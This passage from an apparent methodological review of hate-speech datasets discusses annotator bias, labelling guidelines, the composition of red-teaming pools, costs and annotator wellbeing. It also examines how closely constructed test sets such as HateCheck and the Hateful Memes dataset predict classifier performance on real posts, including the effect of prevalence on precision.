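The evidence on labelling is stronger. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were racist towards Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swear words but no insults to any group. Participants also answered questions about their background and beliefs.

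Participants' beliefs were more strongly related to their ratings than their race was. People who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57). So did people who thought offensive speech should be free from restriction (−0.47) and people who were more conservative (−0.44). Those who believed that hate speech does harm tended to rate the posts as more racist (0.53). Black participants gave the same posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave them 3.59. The two groups' ratings of how racist the posts were did not differ significantly.

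With only five posts of each kind, the results could depend on which posts were chosen, so the researchers had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings for each post. The associations were weaker but mostly in the same direction. Conservative raters in this study also judged posts in African American English to be more offensive and more racist. A classifier trained on their labels would be more likely to flag ordinary posts by Black users.

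Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, the moderation tool. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated slightly more with the ratings of people who held more racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of people who held fewer (0.17). The difference is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the team describes this comparison as a pilot study.

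A team that recruits for a mix of ethnicities may still end up with people who think alike. Sap and colleagues recommend asking annotators a few questions about their attitudes and publishing the answers with the dataset.

### Guidelines that suppress individual views

A platform that wants to enforce one policy needs consistent labels, whatever its annotators personally think. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, annotators give their own opinions, so the labels record a range of beliefs. In prescriptive labelling, they apply detailed rules, and disagreement suggests that someone has made a mistake or the rules are unclear.

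The researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which readers can interpret the same way as alpha.

| What annotators received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The short definition and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

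Detailed guidelines made a huge difference, but a short definition worked no better than asking annotators for their opinions. Many projects that give annotators a paragraph of instructions may therefore be collecting personal views without meaning to. Those labels are hard to use because they don't apply one policy consistently and come from too few people to represent public opinion. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of beliefs would take dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text.

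The prescriptive approach suits adversarial examples better, because showing that a model is wrong requires a rule for what counts as right.

But the experiment shows that guidelines make annotators consistent, not that they make them correct. If the rules overlook reclaimed slurs, 20 people can agree on the wrong label. Sap and colleagues point out that some datasets are biased against African American English even though their annotators followed detailed definitions. Röttger and colleagues themselves recommend a varied pool even for prescriptive work, because no set of rules covers every case.

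Guidelines also help annotators less with writing examples than with labelling them. Annotators can use them to decide whether an entry is hateful, but a writer who doesn't know an expression won't find it in the guidelines if the person who drafted them didn't know it either.

### A few red teamers behind most of the attacks

Red teaming has the same problem of concentration. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 US crowd workers to get Anthropic's chatbots to misbehave. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. The effective number of writers is therefore at most 77, assuming those 50 contributed equally.

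Only 115 workers completed a survey about their background. Of these, 94 were white, ten were Black and one was Hispanic. About two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and nobody was under 25. The team collected the attacks anonymously, so it could not link them to the survey. Nobody can tell whether the 50 most active workers answered the survey or resembled those who did. Even a pool that matched the population would produce skewed data if its most active members were unusual.

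Although 324 workers took part, their attacks had gaps. The models were trained partly on Python code, but no worker asked for a malicious program. Anthropic's own staff found that the chatbot would produce offensive text when told to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the released data. Some workers also asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether they had the expertise to judge the answers.

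The workers' opinions influenced later models too. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, without being given a definition of "harmful". Anthropic then used choices from the largest group of attacks to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is. This is descriptive labelling, but it probably records the views of a few dozen people.

Ganguli and colleagues checked whether very active or very skilled workers had distorted their comparison of chatbots, and found no significant effect. This supports their conclusions about which chatbots were harder to attack, but it provides little evidence about whether the attacks are varied enough to train on.

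### Assigning the task and choosing the judges

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) aims to control both what red teamers attack and who judges the results. In this Google DeepMind study, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and 286 people rated them; many did both.

1. **Structured instructions.** Software fills in a template at random for each conversation. It names a rule to break, how aggressive to be, and a situation to imitate, such as looking for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also names a group to target, such as Black women. The red teamer chooses the topic.
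2. **Demographic matching.** Two people from the targeted group judge whether the chatbot broke the rule. Medical professionals judge medical conversations, and fact-checkers judge those about public affairs.
3. **Arbitration.** Both judges explain their ratings on a four-point scale. If they are at least two points apart, a third person reads both explanations and gives a separate rating and explanation. The dataset keeps all three.

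The instructions spread attacks fairly evenly across ethnic and gender groups, except where the team couldn't recruit enough participants, as with non-binary people and Asian men. The paper also sorts conversations from several projects into 20 topics. Applying the formula for the effective number of writers to those topics gives 7.4 effective topics for STAR and 8.3 for Ganguli's attacks. So the structured instructions didn't broaden coverage overall, but they let the team choose what to cover. More than 40% of STAR's conversations fell into two topics the team had targeted, racism and bias involving women.

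Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier evidence that raters' race, gender and region affect the labels they give, including DICES, a dataset on diversity in judging the safety of chatbots, and a 2022 study by Goyal and colleagues on raters' identity. To test this in their own project, they also had some conversations rated by people outside the targeted group, and found that matching raters to that group changed the labels.

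| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Judged that the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Judged that it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |
| Succeeded, as red teamers, in breaking the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |

Only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant. (The outsiders' figure for the two rules combined is 30% in the paper's text but 39% in its table, and 39% fits the separate results better.) Group members objected more often to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudice. Most conversations were judged only by group members or only by outsiders, so part of the difference could come from the conversations themselves.

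The last row suggests that outsiders attack just as successfully as group members, but success rates don't capture differences in what they write. Two people can both make a chatbot produce a stereotype, one with a cliché and the other with a remark that only members of the group would recognise. The paper doesn't compare what the two kinds of red teamer wrote, which matters more for training data than how often they succeeded.

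Arbitration helps find faults in the rules. The explanations showed, for example, that judges disagreed over whether a fictional story about racism promotes racism. A team could settle that with one sentence in its guidelines. Agreement was still moderate, with an alpha of 0.50.

### Writers with first-hand experience

It is hard to tell from past projects how much the choice of writers matters. Feffer and colleagues found that red teamers have ranged from crowd workers to licensed professionals, but the instructions, time limits and rewards also varied.

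Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied what people with first-hand experience of a stereotype write in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many employers and others regard as less able. Each participant spent about 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts in total and judged 52 successful.

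Many of the scenarios came from the participants' own lives. One participant, who had worked as a private tutor, had heard that parents in one area usually wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and asked the chatbot to write a scene in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university and then mocks the tutor to a friend. Others used job interviews and family meals. The prejudice harms people in these settings, but an outsider might not think of them.

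Participants with first-hand experience of the prejudice still repeated themselves. They reused prompts that had worked and changed the characters. One person made eight attempts, five of which were role-plays where the chatbot played an interviewer, a blind date or someone else with a low opinion of these graduates. People who know a prejudice well still need help varying their prompts, as other writers do.

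The study had no comparison group of outsiders, and participants rated their own success, so it can't show that their attacks were better than outsiders' attacks. Kim and colleagues also selected people who said the stereotype had upset them. The task left participants more distressed. A stronger test would give the same structured instructions to members of a group and to outsiders, then have independent judges compare the range and realism of what each wrote.

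Simulating annotators with a language model is a cheaper option. In an automated version of their persona method, Deng and colleagues had a language model write attacks in the voices of invented red teamers. The attacks succeeded about 45% more often than those of an existing method and were more varied. But the researchers warn that such personas fall far short of real experience and are sometimes stereotypes.

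## Cost, supervision and the care of annotators

A team that samples real posts pays mostly for reading time, because labellers have to read many harmless posts to find each harmful one. A team that hires people to write examples pays for their time, their training and the experts who supervise them. Both kinds of work expose people to abuse for hours at a time, so the budget also has to cover looking after them.

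### What labelling costs

The number of posts a team must label depends on how many hateful ones it wants and how common they are:

posts to label = hateful posts wanted / prevalence

The dataset of Vidgen and colleagues has 22,262 hateful entries. A team would have to label about 3.2 million randomly sampled posts to find that many, at the 0.7% prevalence estimate for Twitter used earlier. Rahman's pooling method, which uses older classifiers to select posts for annotators to read, produced a prevalence of 14.12%. At that rate, the team would need to label about 158,000 posts.

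If three people label each post, as in Rahman's project, the work triples. The table shows the resulting hours and wages, using Vidgen's pay rate of £16 an hour and 10 to 30 seconds per post. Content moderators often have that long to make a decision, according to Spence and DeMarco's *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025).

| | Random sample (0.7% hateful) | Pooled sample (14.12% hateful) |
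|---|---|---|
| Posts to label | 3.2 million | 158,000 |
| Labels, at three per post | 9.5 million | 473,000 |
| Hours of work | 26,500 to 79,500 | 1,300 to 3,900 |
| Wages | £424,000 to £1.27 million | £21,000 to £63,000 |

These figures leave out training, management and the cost of obtaining the posts. The pooled column is also optimistic. Rahman's team labelled only about 5,000 tweets. A team that needed 30 times as many might have to accept posts that the classifiers scored lower, and fewer of those would be hateful.

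One way to save money is to have one person read every post and ask two others only about the posts that person flags, but then nobody would catch the hateful posts the first reader missed.

The extra reading in a random sample gives the team an estimate of how common hateful posts are, along with more than three million ordinary harmless posts. But a team that only wants hateful examples is paying for a lot of reading it doesn't need.

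### What writing costs

Vidgen's 20 annotators earned £16 an hour, nearly 50% above the local living wage. They chose their own hours over four or 12 weeks, and the paper doesn't report the total hours worked, so readers can't calculate the cost of an entry.

The wages also covered time annotators spent on tasks other than writing. Each annotator attended an introductory session, half a day of training, at least one individual session and a short meeting every working day. Annotators completed a test assignment before they started and received feedback after each round. Two experts in online hate supervised the work and answered questions over a messaging service.

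Those experts also reviewed 1,011 disputed entries in round 1, 760 in round 2, 981 in round 3 and 967 in round 4. That is about one review for every 11 entries in the finished dataset. Even the entries they discarded had already taken one person time to write and another time to check.

When annotators write the examples, a team therefore doesn't have to search for hateful posts, but at least one other person still has to read and label nearly every text. Up to five people checked some of Vidgen's texts.

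To have annotators write against a live model, the team also needed a website for entering texts and a model that answered quickly. Training each version of the model took up to about a day on eight graphics processors, which is a small expense by today's standards.

GAHD, the German dataset, shows how a smaller budget can work. Goldzycher and colleagues hired seven annotators for 30 hours each and later spent their remaining money on two more. For about two thirds of the roughly 11,000 examples, annotators only had to check the text, not write it.

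The researchers also did the expert work themselves, settling 208 disagreements in round 1 and checking all 1,253 edited examples in round 4. The 210 hours don't include this time, and a team without researchers willing to do the work would have to pay someone else to do it.

Red teaming is also expensive, and companies have found ways to pass on the cost. In their essay *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) describe companies that compensate outside experts with recognition or free use of their models instead of money. Other companies send the work to contractors, often overseas. Gillespie and colleagues warn that outsourcing makes it harder to trace who did the work and to protect them.

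### How supervision improves the data and narrows it

Close supervision lets a team correct its guidelines while annotators are still working. After GAHD's first round, the researchers found that annotators disagreed about whether migrants from countries such as the United States or France were a protected group, how to label a quotation when the writer's own view was unclear, and how to treat threats against no particular group. They settled all three in the guidelines, and an expert then reviewed every round 1 example and adjusted the labels. If the researchers had found the disagreements only at the end, the expert would have had about five times as many examples to review.

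Supervisors can also discover that one annotator has misunderstood the task. In round 3, GAHD's annotators labelled 87 news sentences as hateful, and an expert who checked those labels disagreed with 40 of them. The disputed labels came from a single annotator, who had counted attacks on groups that the definition of hate speech did not cover and treated quoted hate as the writer's own view.

Early checks matter more for annotator-written data than for sampled data, because relabelling can't fix repetitive text. Vidgen's team noticed the fill-in-the-blank sentences after round 2, when half the project remained and there was still time to ban them.

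Supervisors also influence what goes into the dataset. Vidgen's project leaders decided what counted as hate and which groups to cover, and in GAHD the people who wrote the rules also settled disputes. Annotators may learn to write whatever their supervisor approves of, so a kind of insult the supervisor doesn't recognise may disappear from the dataset unnoticed.

This is less likely if annotators can change the supervisors' minds. In GAHD, for example, the researchers accepted the annotators' reasons for keeping untranslated English slurs. A team could also leave part of each round without assigned topics and ask someone outside the project to judge a sample of the disputed entries.

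### Red teaming inside organisations

Employers can narrow the range of the data much more than a careful research team does. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Most worked for technology companies or universities, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year.

Testing usually began after developers had built the product, and sometimes just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and a delay. One red teamer said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that they should let the "blue team", the staff defending the system, win. Another helped break into a weather prediction system and pause its sensors. His managers were furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

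Other limits came from the instructions. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A red teamer at a social media company said his team's discussions never went beyond its assigned keywords. Working from assigned terms has the same weakness as collecting posts by keyword.

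Working closely with the developers can also make red teamers less inventive. One interviewee said that people who know how a model was trained look for faults in that training and overlook other kinds of attack. Another said a manager had told testers to avoid any method already published online, assuming engineers would have fixed the weaknesses it exploits. That rule encourages new ideas, but it stops testers from checking whether those weaknesses were fixed.

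Red teamers often had too little authority to object. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Gillespie and colleagues write that permanent staff have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request or speak publicly about what they find.

The study is small, and Ren and colleagues found many of the participants through other participants. The emphasis on banned terms may also be partly due to Chinese regulation. The interviews don't show how common these problems are, but they give a reason to ask who commissioned a set of attacks and what the testers were allowed to look for. A dataset may contain few attacks of some kind because the model resists them well or because someone told the testers not to try them.

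### What the work does to people

The methods that make hateful examples cheaper to collect also expose labellers to a higher proportion of hateful content. About one post in 140 is hateful in a random sample with a prevalence of 0.7%, compared with one in seven in a pooled sample and more than half of the examples in Vidgen's dataset.

The best evidence about people who read abuse comes from content moderators. Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 moderators at one international company, about 80% of its moderation staff. Of those surveyed, 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores that suggest clinical depression.

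Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Those who saw it less than monthly scored about the same as the weekly and monthly group. This suggests that spreading the worst material among more people could help, but doesn't prove it, because the survey took place at a single point in time and distressed people may notice or remember more distressing content.

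These figures may not carry over to people who label text, because moderators often review images and video, and over a third of the moderators saw child sexual abuse material. On the other hand, the survey didn't include anyone who had already left the job because of it.

Writers face an additional strain because they have to think like the people they imitate. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red team AI systems, and interviewed 22. One interviewee described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, much as Vidgen's annotators did in rounds 3 and 4.

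Some of these workers suffered moral injury, the guilt or shame that comes from acting against one's own values. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. But only nine people in the survey did red teaming, too few to tell how common this is.

In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes red teaming different from moderation. They cite actors who have had nightmares about their characters' traumas, and a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants in that experiment gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real, and showed physical signs of stress even when the learner communicated only by text. The comparison is reasonable but provides indirect evidence about people who write hateful sentences for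 a classifier. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that the red teamers in Anthropic's study felt positive about the work.

Kim and colleagues measured the effects directly in 20 people who red teamed a chatbot about a prejudice against graduates like themselves. After at most 45 minutes, participants' distress and negative mood had risen, with effect sizes of about 1 (psychologists usually call 0.8 large). They also expected more prejudice from others and thought less well of their group's standing, but their personal self-esteem didn't change significantly.

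Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 said the session was too short and wanted to continue. Asking annotators whether they want to continue is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether the work is hurting them.

The strain may also affect the data. Deng and colleagues observed 11 people red teaming in the voice of an invented character. Participants were more reluctant to make the content more harmful when they wrote in the first person than when they described the character in the third person. Annotators who must write in the first person may therefore produce milder examples than real abusers do. Writing in the third person might be easier on them, but the examples would look less like real posts.

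### Protections and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested very few protections on people who write adversarial examples. Vidgen's team followed published guidance on protecting and monitoring annotators, and kept the group small partly so that it could look after everyone. The paper doesn't report how the annotators fared. A larger group would reduce each person's exposure and add variety to the data, but there would be more people to train and monitor.

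Kim and colleagues took unusual care of their participants. They excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma and gave them information about counselling. Trained staff watched for distress during the task, and participants could stop at any time on full pay. Afterwards, participants had a break of at least five minutes with a guided breathing exercise, then an interview, a debriefing and details of free counselling. Nobody reported lasting distress. But the researchers measured distress only before and after the task, not after the break, and had no comparison group, so it isn't clear which precautions helped, if any.

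Facebook lets its moderators blur pictures or view them in black and white. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) is the most rigorous test of a protective measure. It randomly assigned 309 people to judge blurred, black-and-white or unaltered images, many of them disturbing. Neither change protected people's mood or reduced their anxiety or unwanted memories of the images. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, and the altered images again made no significant difference to mood or anxiety.

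Most participants weren't moderators and saw only 32 images, so the results don't rule out a benefit over months of work. In an earlier study that Lewitzka and colleagues describe, real moderators had more positive moods during two weeks of viewing images in black and white, though their negative moods didn't change. Text has no obvious equivalent, because an annotator has to read the words to judge them.

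The evidence for training people to cope is weaker. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, which offered them regular resilience sessions during paid hours. The main measure was secondary traumatic stress, trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average score was 21.1 in the first three months of employment and 21.2 after about a year.

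Only 131 of the 311 moderators completed the last survey. They had started with slightly less stress than the full group, so some of the more strained moderators may have dropped out. Burnout also became slightly worse according to the paper's tables, although its abstract calls the change a decline. The researchers work for TaskUs. Stress didn't rise much among the moderators who stayed, but without a comparison group that didn't get the training, the study can't show that the programme was the reason.

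Counselling is the protection companies offer most often. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, though distress could also make people more suspicious of the service. An employer can address worries about confidentiality cheaply by using an outside counselling service that doesn't report to managers.

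Support from colleagues may matter as much. *When Testing AI Tests Us* cites an earlier survey in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while those who used mental health services were no less distressed. This supports holding regular team meetings like Vidgen's, despite the risk that annotators will pick up each other's tricks. Confidentiality agreements shouldn't stop people from talking about how the work affects them.

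Pendse and colleagues suggest that people who write as abusers borrow from actors, who use set routines to step out of a role and talk about how it felt. A remote annotator could keep a separate computer account for hateful writing and log out of it at the end of each session. Such routines cost almost nothing, but nobody has tested them on red teamers.

Some red teamers in Zhang's study felt better when they worked from a ready-made list of prompts, because they could tell themselves they hadn't come up with the words. Such a list suits a team that wants to test a model on known attacks, but if the team needs new examples, someone still has to write them.

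Most of the companies in Ren's study offered no psychological support, and staff relied on each other or kept quiet. One woman said her employer gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women after male colleagues complained about its effects or left. She said managers considered women more stable and less likely to quit. This is one person's account, but it shows why a team should record who does the most distressing work and let people refuse it without losing pay.

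## Checking whether the data resembles real content

After annotators have written and checked their examples, a team still doesn't know how well a classifier's scores on them predict its performance on real posts. That depends largely on how closely the dataset resembles the content the classifier will process.

### Three kinds of realism

A single example is plausible if someone could really have posted it. "Sour misanthropes", the insult from the rare-word exercise in Vidgen's project, fails that test.

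A dataset has a realistic mix if its topics, targets and types of abuse appear in about the same proportions as on the platform. A dataset of a thousand insults about one religion would have an unrealistic mix, even if each insult were believable.

A dataset has realistic prevalence if its share of harmful content matches the platform's. More than half of Vidgen's dataset is hateful, a far higher share than on a real platform.

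Training data doesn't need to resemble real content in every way. Realistic prevalence would leave a classifier with hardly any hate to learn from, and a realistic mix would include almost nothing about small minorities. Resemblance matters more in test sets, because people use the scores to predict how well a classifier will do on a platform. A team can correct a score for unrealistic prevalence with simple arithmetic, and for an unrealistic mix if it knows the real one, but it has to replace implausible examples.

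### Constructed memes and real ones

In 2020 Facebook released the Hateful Memes Challenge, a dataset of memes made by pairing images with captions. Whether a meme is hateful depends on the image and caption together, so a classifier has to use both.

Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021), in *Memes in the Wild*, compared these memes with 2,840 from Pinterest, an image-sharing site. They found the Pinterest memes with keyword searches and labelled each one according to its search term. Memes from searches such as "sexist memes" were labelled hateful, and those from searches such as "wholesome" or "food" were labelled harmless. This method labelled 37% of the Pinterest memes hateful.

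The Facebook dataset contains only traditional memes, which are pictures with captions. Pinterest also had plain text and screenshots, including some of conversations. The researchers used an image classifier to estimate the share of each type.

| Type of meme | Facebook | Pinterest |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 95.6% | 77.3% |
| Text only | 1.4% | 15.3% |
| Screenshot | 3.0% | 7.4% |

The classifier put 4.4% of the Facebook memes in the other two rows by mistake. Similar mistakes on the Pinterest memes could explain much of the difference in screenshots, but not the difference in text-only memes.

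Facebook also supplied every caption as clean text. On a real platform, software has to read the words from the image, and it makes errors. To see how much these differences matter, Kirk and colleagues tested models already trained on Facebook's memes with both Facebook and Pinterest memes. Both samples were 37% hateful, so prevalence can't explain any difference in F1 scores.

| Model | Facebook, clean captions | Facebook, captions read by software | Pinterest, captions read by software |
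|---|---|---|---|
| Late Fusion (image and text) | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Concat BERT (image and text) | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT-Grid (image and text) | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text BERT (text only) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Image-Grid (image only) | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 |
| CLIP, not trained on Facebook's memes | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.543 |
| CLIP, trained on Facebook's memes | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

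The paper reports that Late Fusion scored 12 points lower on Pinterest memes than on Facebook's own, with software reading the captions in both samples. But in the paper's table, the drop under those conditions is 9.4 points, from 0.471 to 0.377. The 12-point figure instead compares the Pinterest score with 0.499, the score on Facebook's memes with clean captions. The difference of about three points comes from misread captions on Facebook's memes.

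Most of the other models did no worse on Pinterest. When software read the captions in both samples, only Late Fusion and Concat BERT scored lower there. The discussion section says that MMBT-Grid also scored lower, but the paper's table shows a small rise.

CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, had the highest and most stable scores. Kirk and colleagues credit this broad training, which is plausible, but neither version of CLIP used the extracted captions, so misread words couldn't affect its scores.

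The Pinterest labels are a bigger problem. Nobody labelled the memes by hand, and a search for "offensive memes" can return jokes that are rude but not hateful. The scores therefore partly measure how closely each model's predictions match Pinterest's search results. Keyword searches don't produce a representative sample either. The study shows convincingly that the constructed memes were too uniform and their captions too clean, but not how well the models would detect hate on Pinterest.

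### A random day on Twitter

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, built a far more representative sample. They removed retweets from the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours starting September 21, 2022. They then drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and each of four countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), or 240,000 in total.

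The team hired 36 annotators, three for each language or country. They practised on existing datasets until their agreement (alpha) reached 0.7, then labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Each tweet received the label the majority chose. Offensive tweets contain insults or swearing but don't attack anyone for belonging to a group. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

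The researchers tested popular open hate speech classifiers, the moderation tool Perspective, and two small general-purpose language models. They ran each on HateDay and on a combination of existing academic datasets. For the six languages HateCheck covers, they also ran each on its functional tests, which are short constructed cases. Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and only 9.4% on HateDay.

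### How much of the gap is arithmetic

Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks posts. To calculate it, researchers sort the posts from highest score to lowest and go down the list. At each hateful post, they note what share of the posts so far are hateful, then average those shares. If a list has two hateful posts, in first and fourth place, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, so average precision is 75%.

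A random ranking spreads hateful posts evenly through the list, so its average precision is about equal to the share of posts that are hateful. That share is 69% on the English version of HateCheck and 0.7% on HateDay. The models' average precision of 87.2% on HateCheck is therefore only about 1.3 times what random ranking would achieve, while their 9.4% on HateDay is about 13 times.

The effect of prevalence on ordinary precision follows a simple formula:

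precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flags. In Vidgen's project, the round 4 target model correctly classified 95% of the hateful cases in HateCheck and 93% of the harmless ones, so its false positive rate was 7%. The table shows what would happen with 100,000 posts if these error rates stayed the same.

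| | 54% hateful, as in Vidgen's dataset | 0.7% hateful, as in HateDay |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 54,000 | 700 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 51,300 | 665 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 3,220 | 6,951 |
| Precision | 94% | 9% |

On real tweets, 10 out of 11 flags would be false alarms, even though the classifier hasn't become any worse at telling hate from harmless text. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to clear 99.3% of harmless posts instead of 93%.

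Prevalence can also change which classifier is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are AI-generated, a single detector has a precision of 57%, while a combination of several has only 13% because it raises more than nine times as many false alarms. The combination looks better in the paper's main results.

But error rates may differ on real content. Tonneau and colleagues tested the model from Vidgen's project, so it is possible to check.

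| Model | HateCheck | Academic datasets | HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen's round 4 model (English) | 98.7% | 55.3% | 4.2% |
| BERTweet classifier (English) | 82.2% | 38.2% | 9.0% |
| Perspective (English) | 95.1% | 52.9% or 58.9% | 10.1% |
| GAHD model (German) | 97.2% | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Perspective (German) | 96.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |

(The paper gives two figures for Perspective on the English academic datasets.)

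Of the three English models, Vidgen's scored highest on HateCheck and lowest on the real tweets in HateDay. The English sample contains only about 80 hateful tweets, so the exact scores are uncertain, but a high HateCheck score clearly didn't predict a high HateDay score. The German model did as well as Perspective on real tweets. Its training data included real tweets and newspaper comments as well as GAHD, but a comparison across two languages can't show whether that helped.

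By a rough calculation, the rarity of hateful tweets explains only part of the drop for Vidgen's model. If the model's scores for hateful and harmless texts each followed a bell curve of the same width, error rates of 5% and 7% would give an average precision of about 60% in English, where 0.4% of tweets are hateful. The actual figure was 4.2%, so the model must have been much worse at telling hateful from harmless text in real tweets than in HateCheck cases.

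By contrast, the average model did better than the same assumption predicts. An average precision of 87.2% on HateCheck corresponds to about 3% at a prevalence of 0.7%, but the models averaged 9.4%. HateCheck is deliberately difficult, and most of these models had not trained on texts like it. The drop from 87.2% to 9.4% could therefore be due entirely to prevalence, and HateCheck was most misleading about the model whose training data most resembled it.

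### Why classifiers struggle with real tweets

Posts that are offensive but not hateful are a major source of false alarms. They were between 2.5 times (in French) and 19 times (in Portuguese) as common as hateful posts, and the two share much of their vocabulary. Among the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country scored highest, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful. An annotator-written dataset can contain plenty of harmless swearing and still not prepare a classifier for a platform where insults are much more common than hate.

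Models also flagged neutral tweets that quoted someone else's hateful remark, and tweets that would have been hateful with a few letters changed. Other tweets were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the conversation.

The hateful tweets that models missed were more often about politics or gender than hateful tweets overall. Political groups were among the most common targets in HateDay and were targeted in 66% of hateful German tweets, such as "Greens are vermin". Academic datasets include far less hate against these groups, partly because many definitions of hate speech don't cover politics. If a classifier uses a narrower definition than HateDay, some of its apparent misses reflect differences in what counts as hate.

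To test whether the mix of targets mattered, Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets that academic datasets focus on with the targets in HateDay, separately for each language and country. The more similar the two were, the better the models performed (a correlation of 0.76). The amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance.

This suggests that collecting data on the right targets matters more than collecting more data. But the correlation is based on only 12 languages and countries, and prevalence may explain part of it. India, for example, had both the highest prevalence and the highest average precision (43%), and average precision tends to rise with prevalence regardless of model quality.

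Real content can also be ambiguous. The three annotators disagreed more often on the hateful tweets that were missed than on hateful tweets in general, and even a perfect classifier would lose points on the tweets they disagreed about.

HateDay covers only the text of tweets from a single day on one platform, and its Kenyan sample has just 31 hateful tweets. The language models in the test were also small and date from 2024.

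### A larger sample and newer models

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, expanded the dataset to 540,000 tweets from the same day. About two thirds were a random sample. For the rest, tweets with more likes, replies and shares had a higher chance of selection. They also changed the definition of hate to match Twitter's policy at the time, which did not list political groups as protected.

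Under the new definition, average prevalence across the eight languages was 0.29%. At that rate, the precision of the classifier in the earlier example would fall from 9% to 4%. A platform's prevalence therefore depends on its rules as well as its users, and a team should measure it with the same definition it uses for its classifier.

The best conventional classifier for each language or country had an average precision between 2% (Turkish) and 31% (French). In English, Perspective scored 11%, about the same as before. Because hateful tweets were only half as common, it had improved relative to a random ranking. This suggests that some of its earlier misses were political insults, which it may never have been meant to catch.

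The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, a large language model OpenAI released in late 2025, giving it a definition of hate speech but no training on their data. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging so many harmless ones that its precision was very low. This may be partly because its instructions defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, while the annotators looked for direct attacks or incitement to violence. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so this result doesn't show the limit of what AI can do.

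A classifier with low precision can still be useful for choosing what moderators should read. The 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores included about half of the hateful tweets, although only one in 22 of these high-scoring tweets was hateful.

Perspective was the best conventional classifier in 11 of the 12 languages and countries, but its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, researchers won't be able to repeat the part of this comparison that uses Perspective. Tonneau and colleagues published each model's score for every tweet, so researchers can still compare a new classifier with Perspective's saved results.

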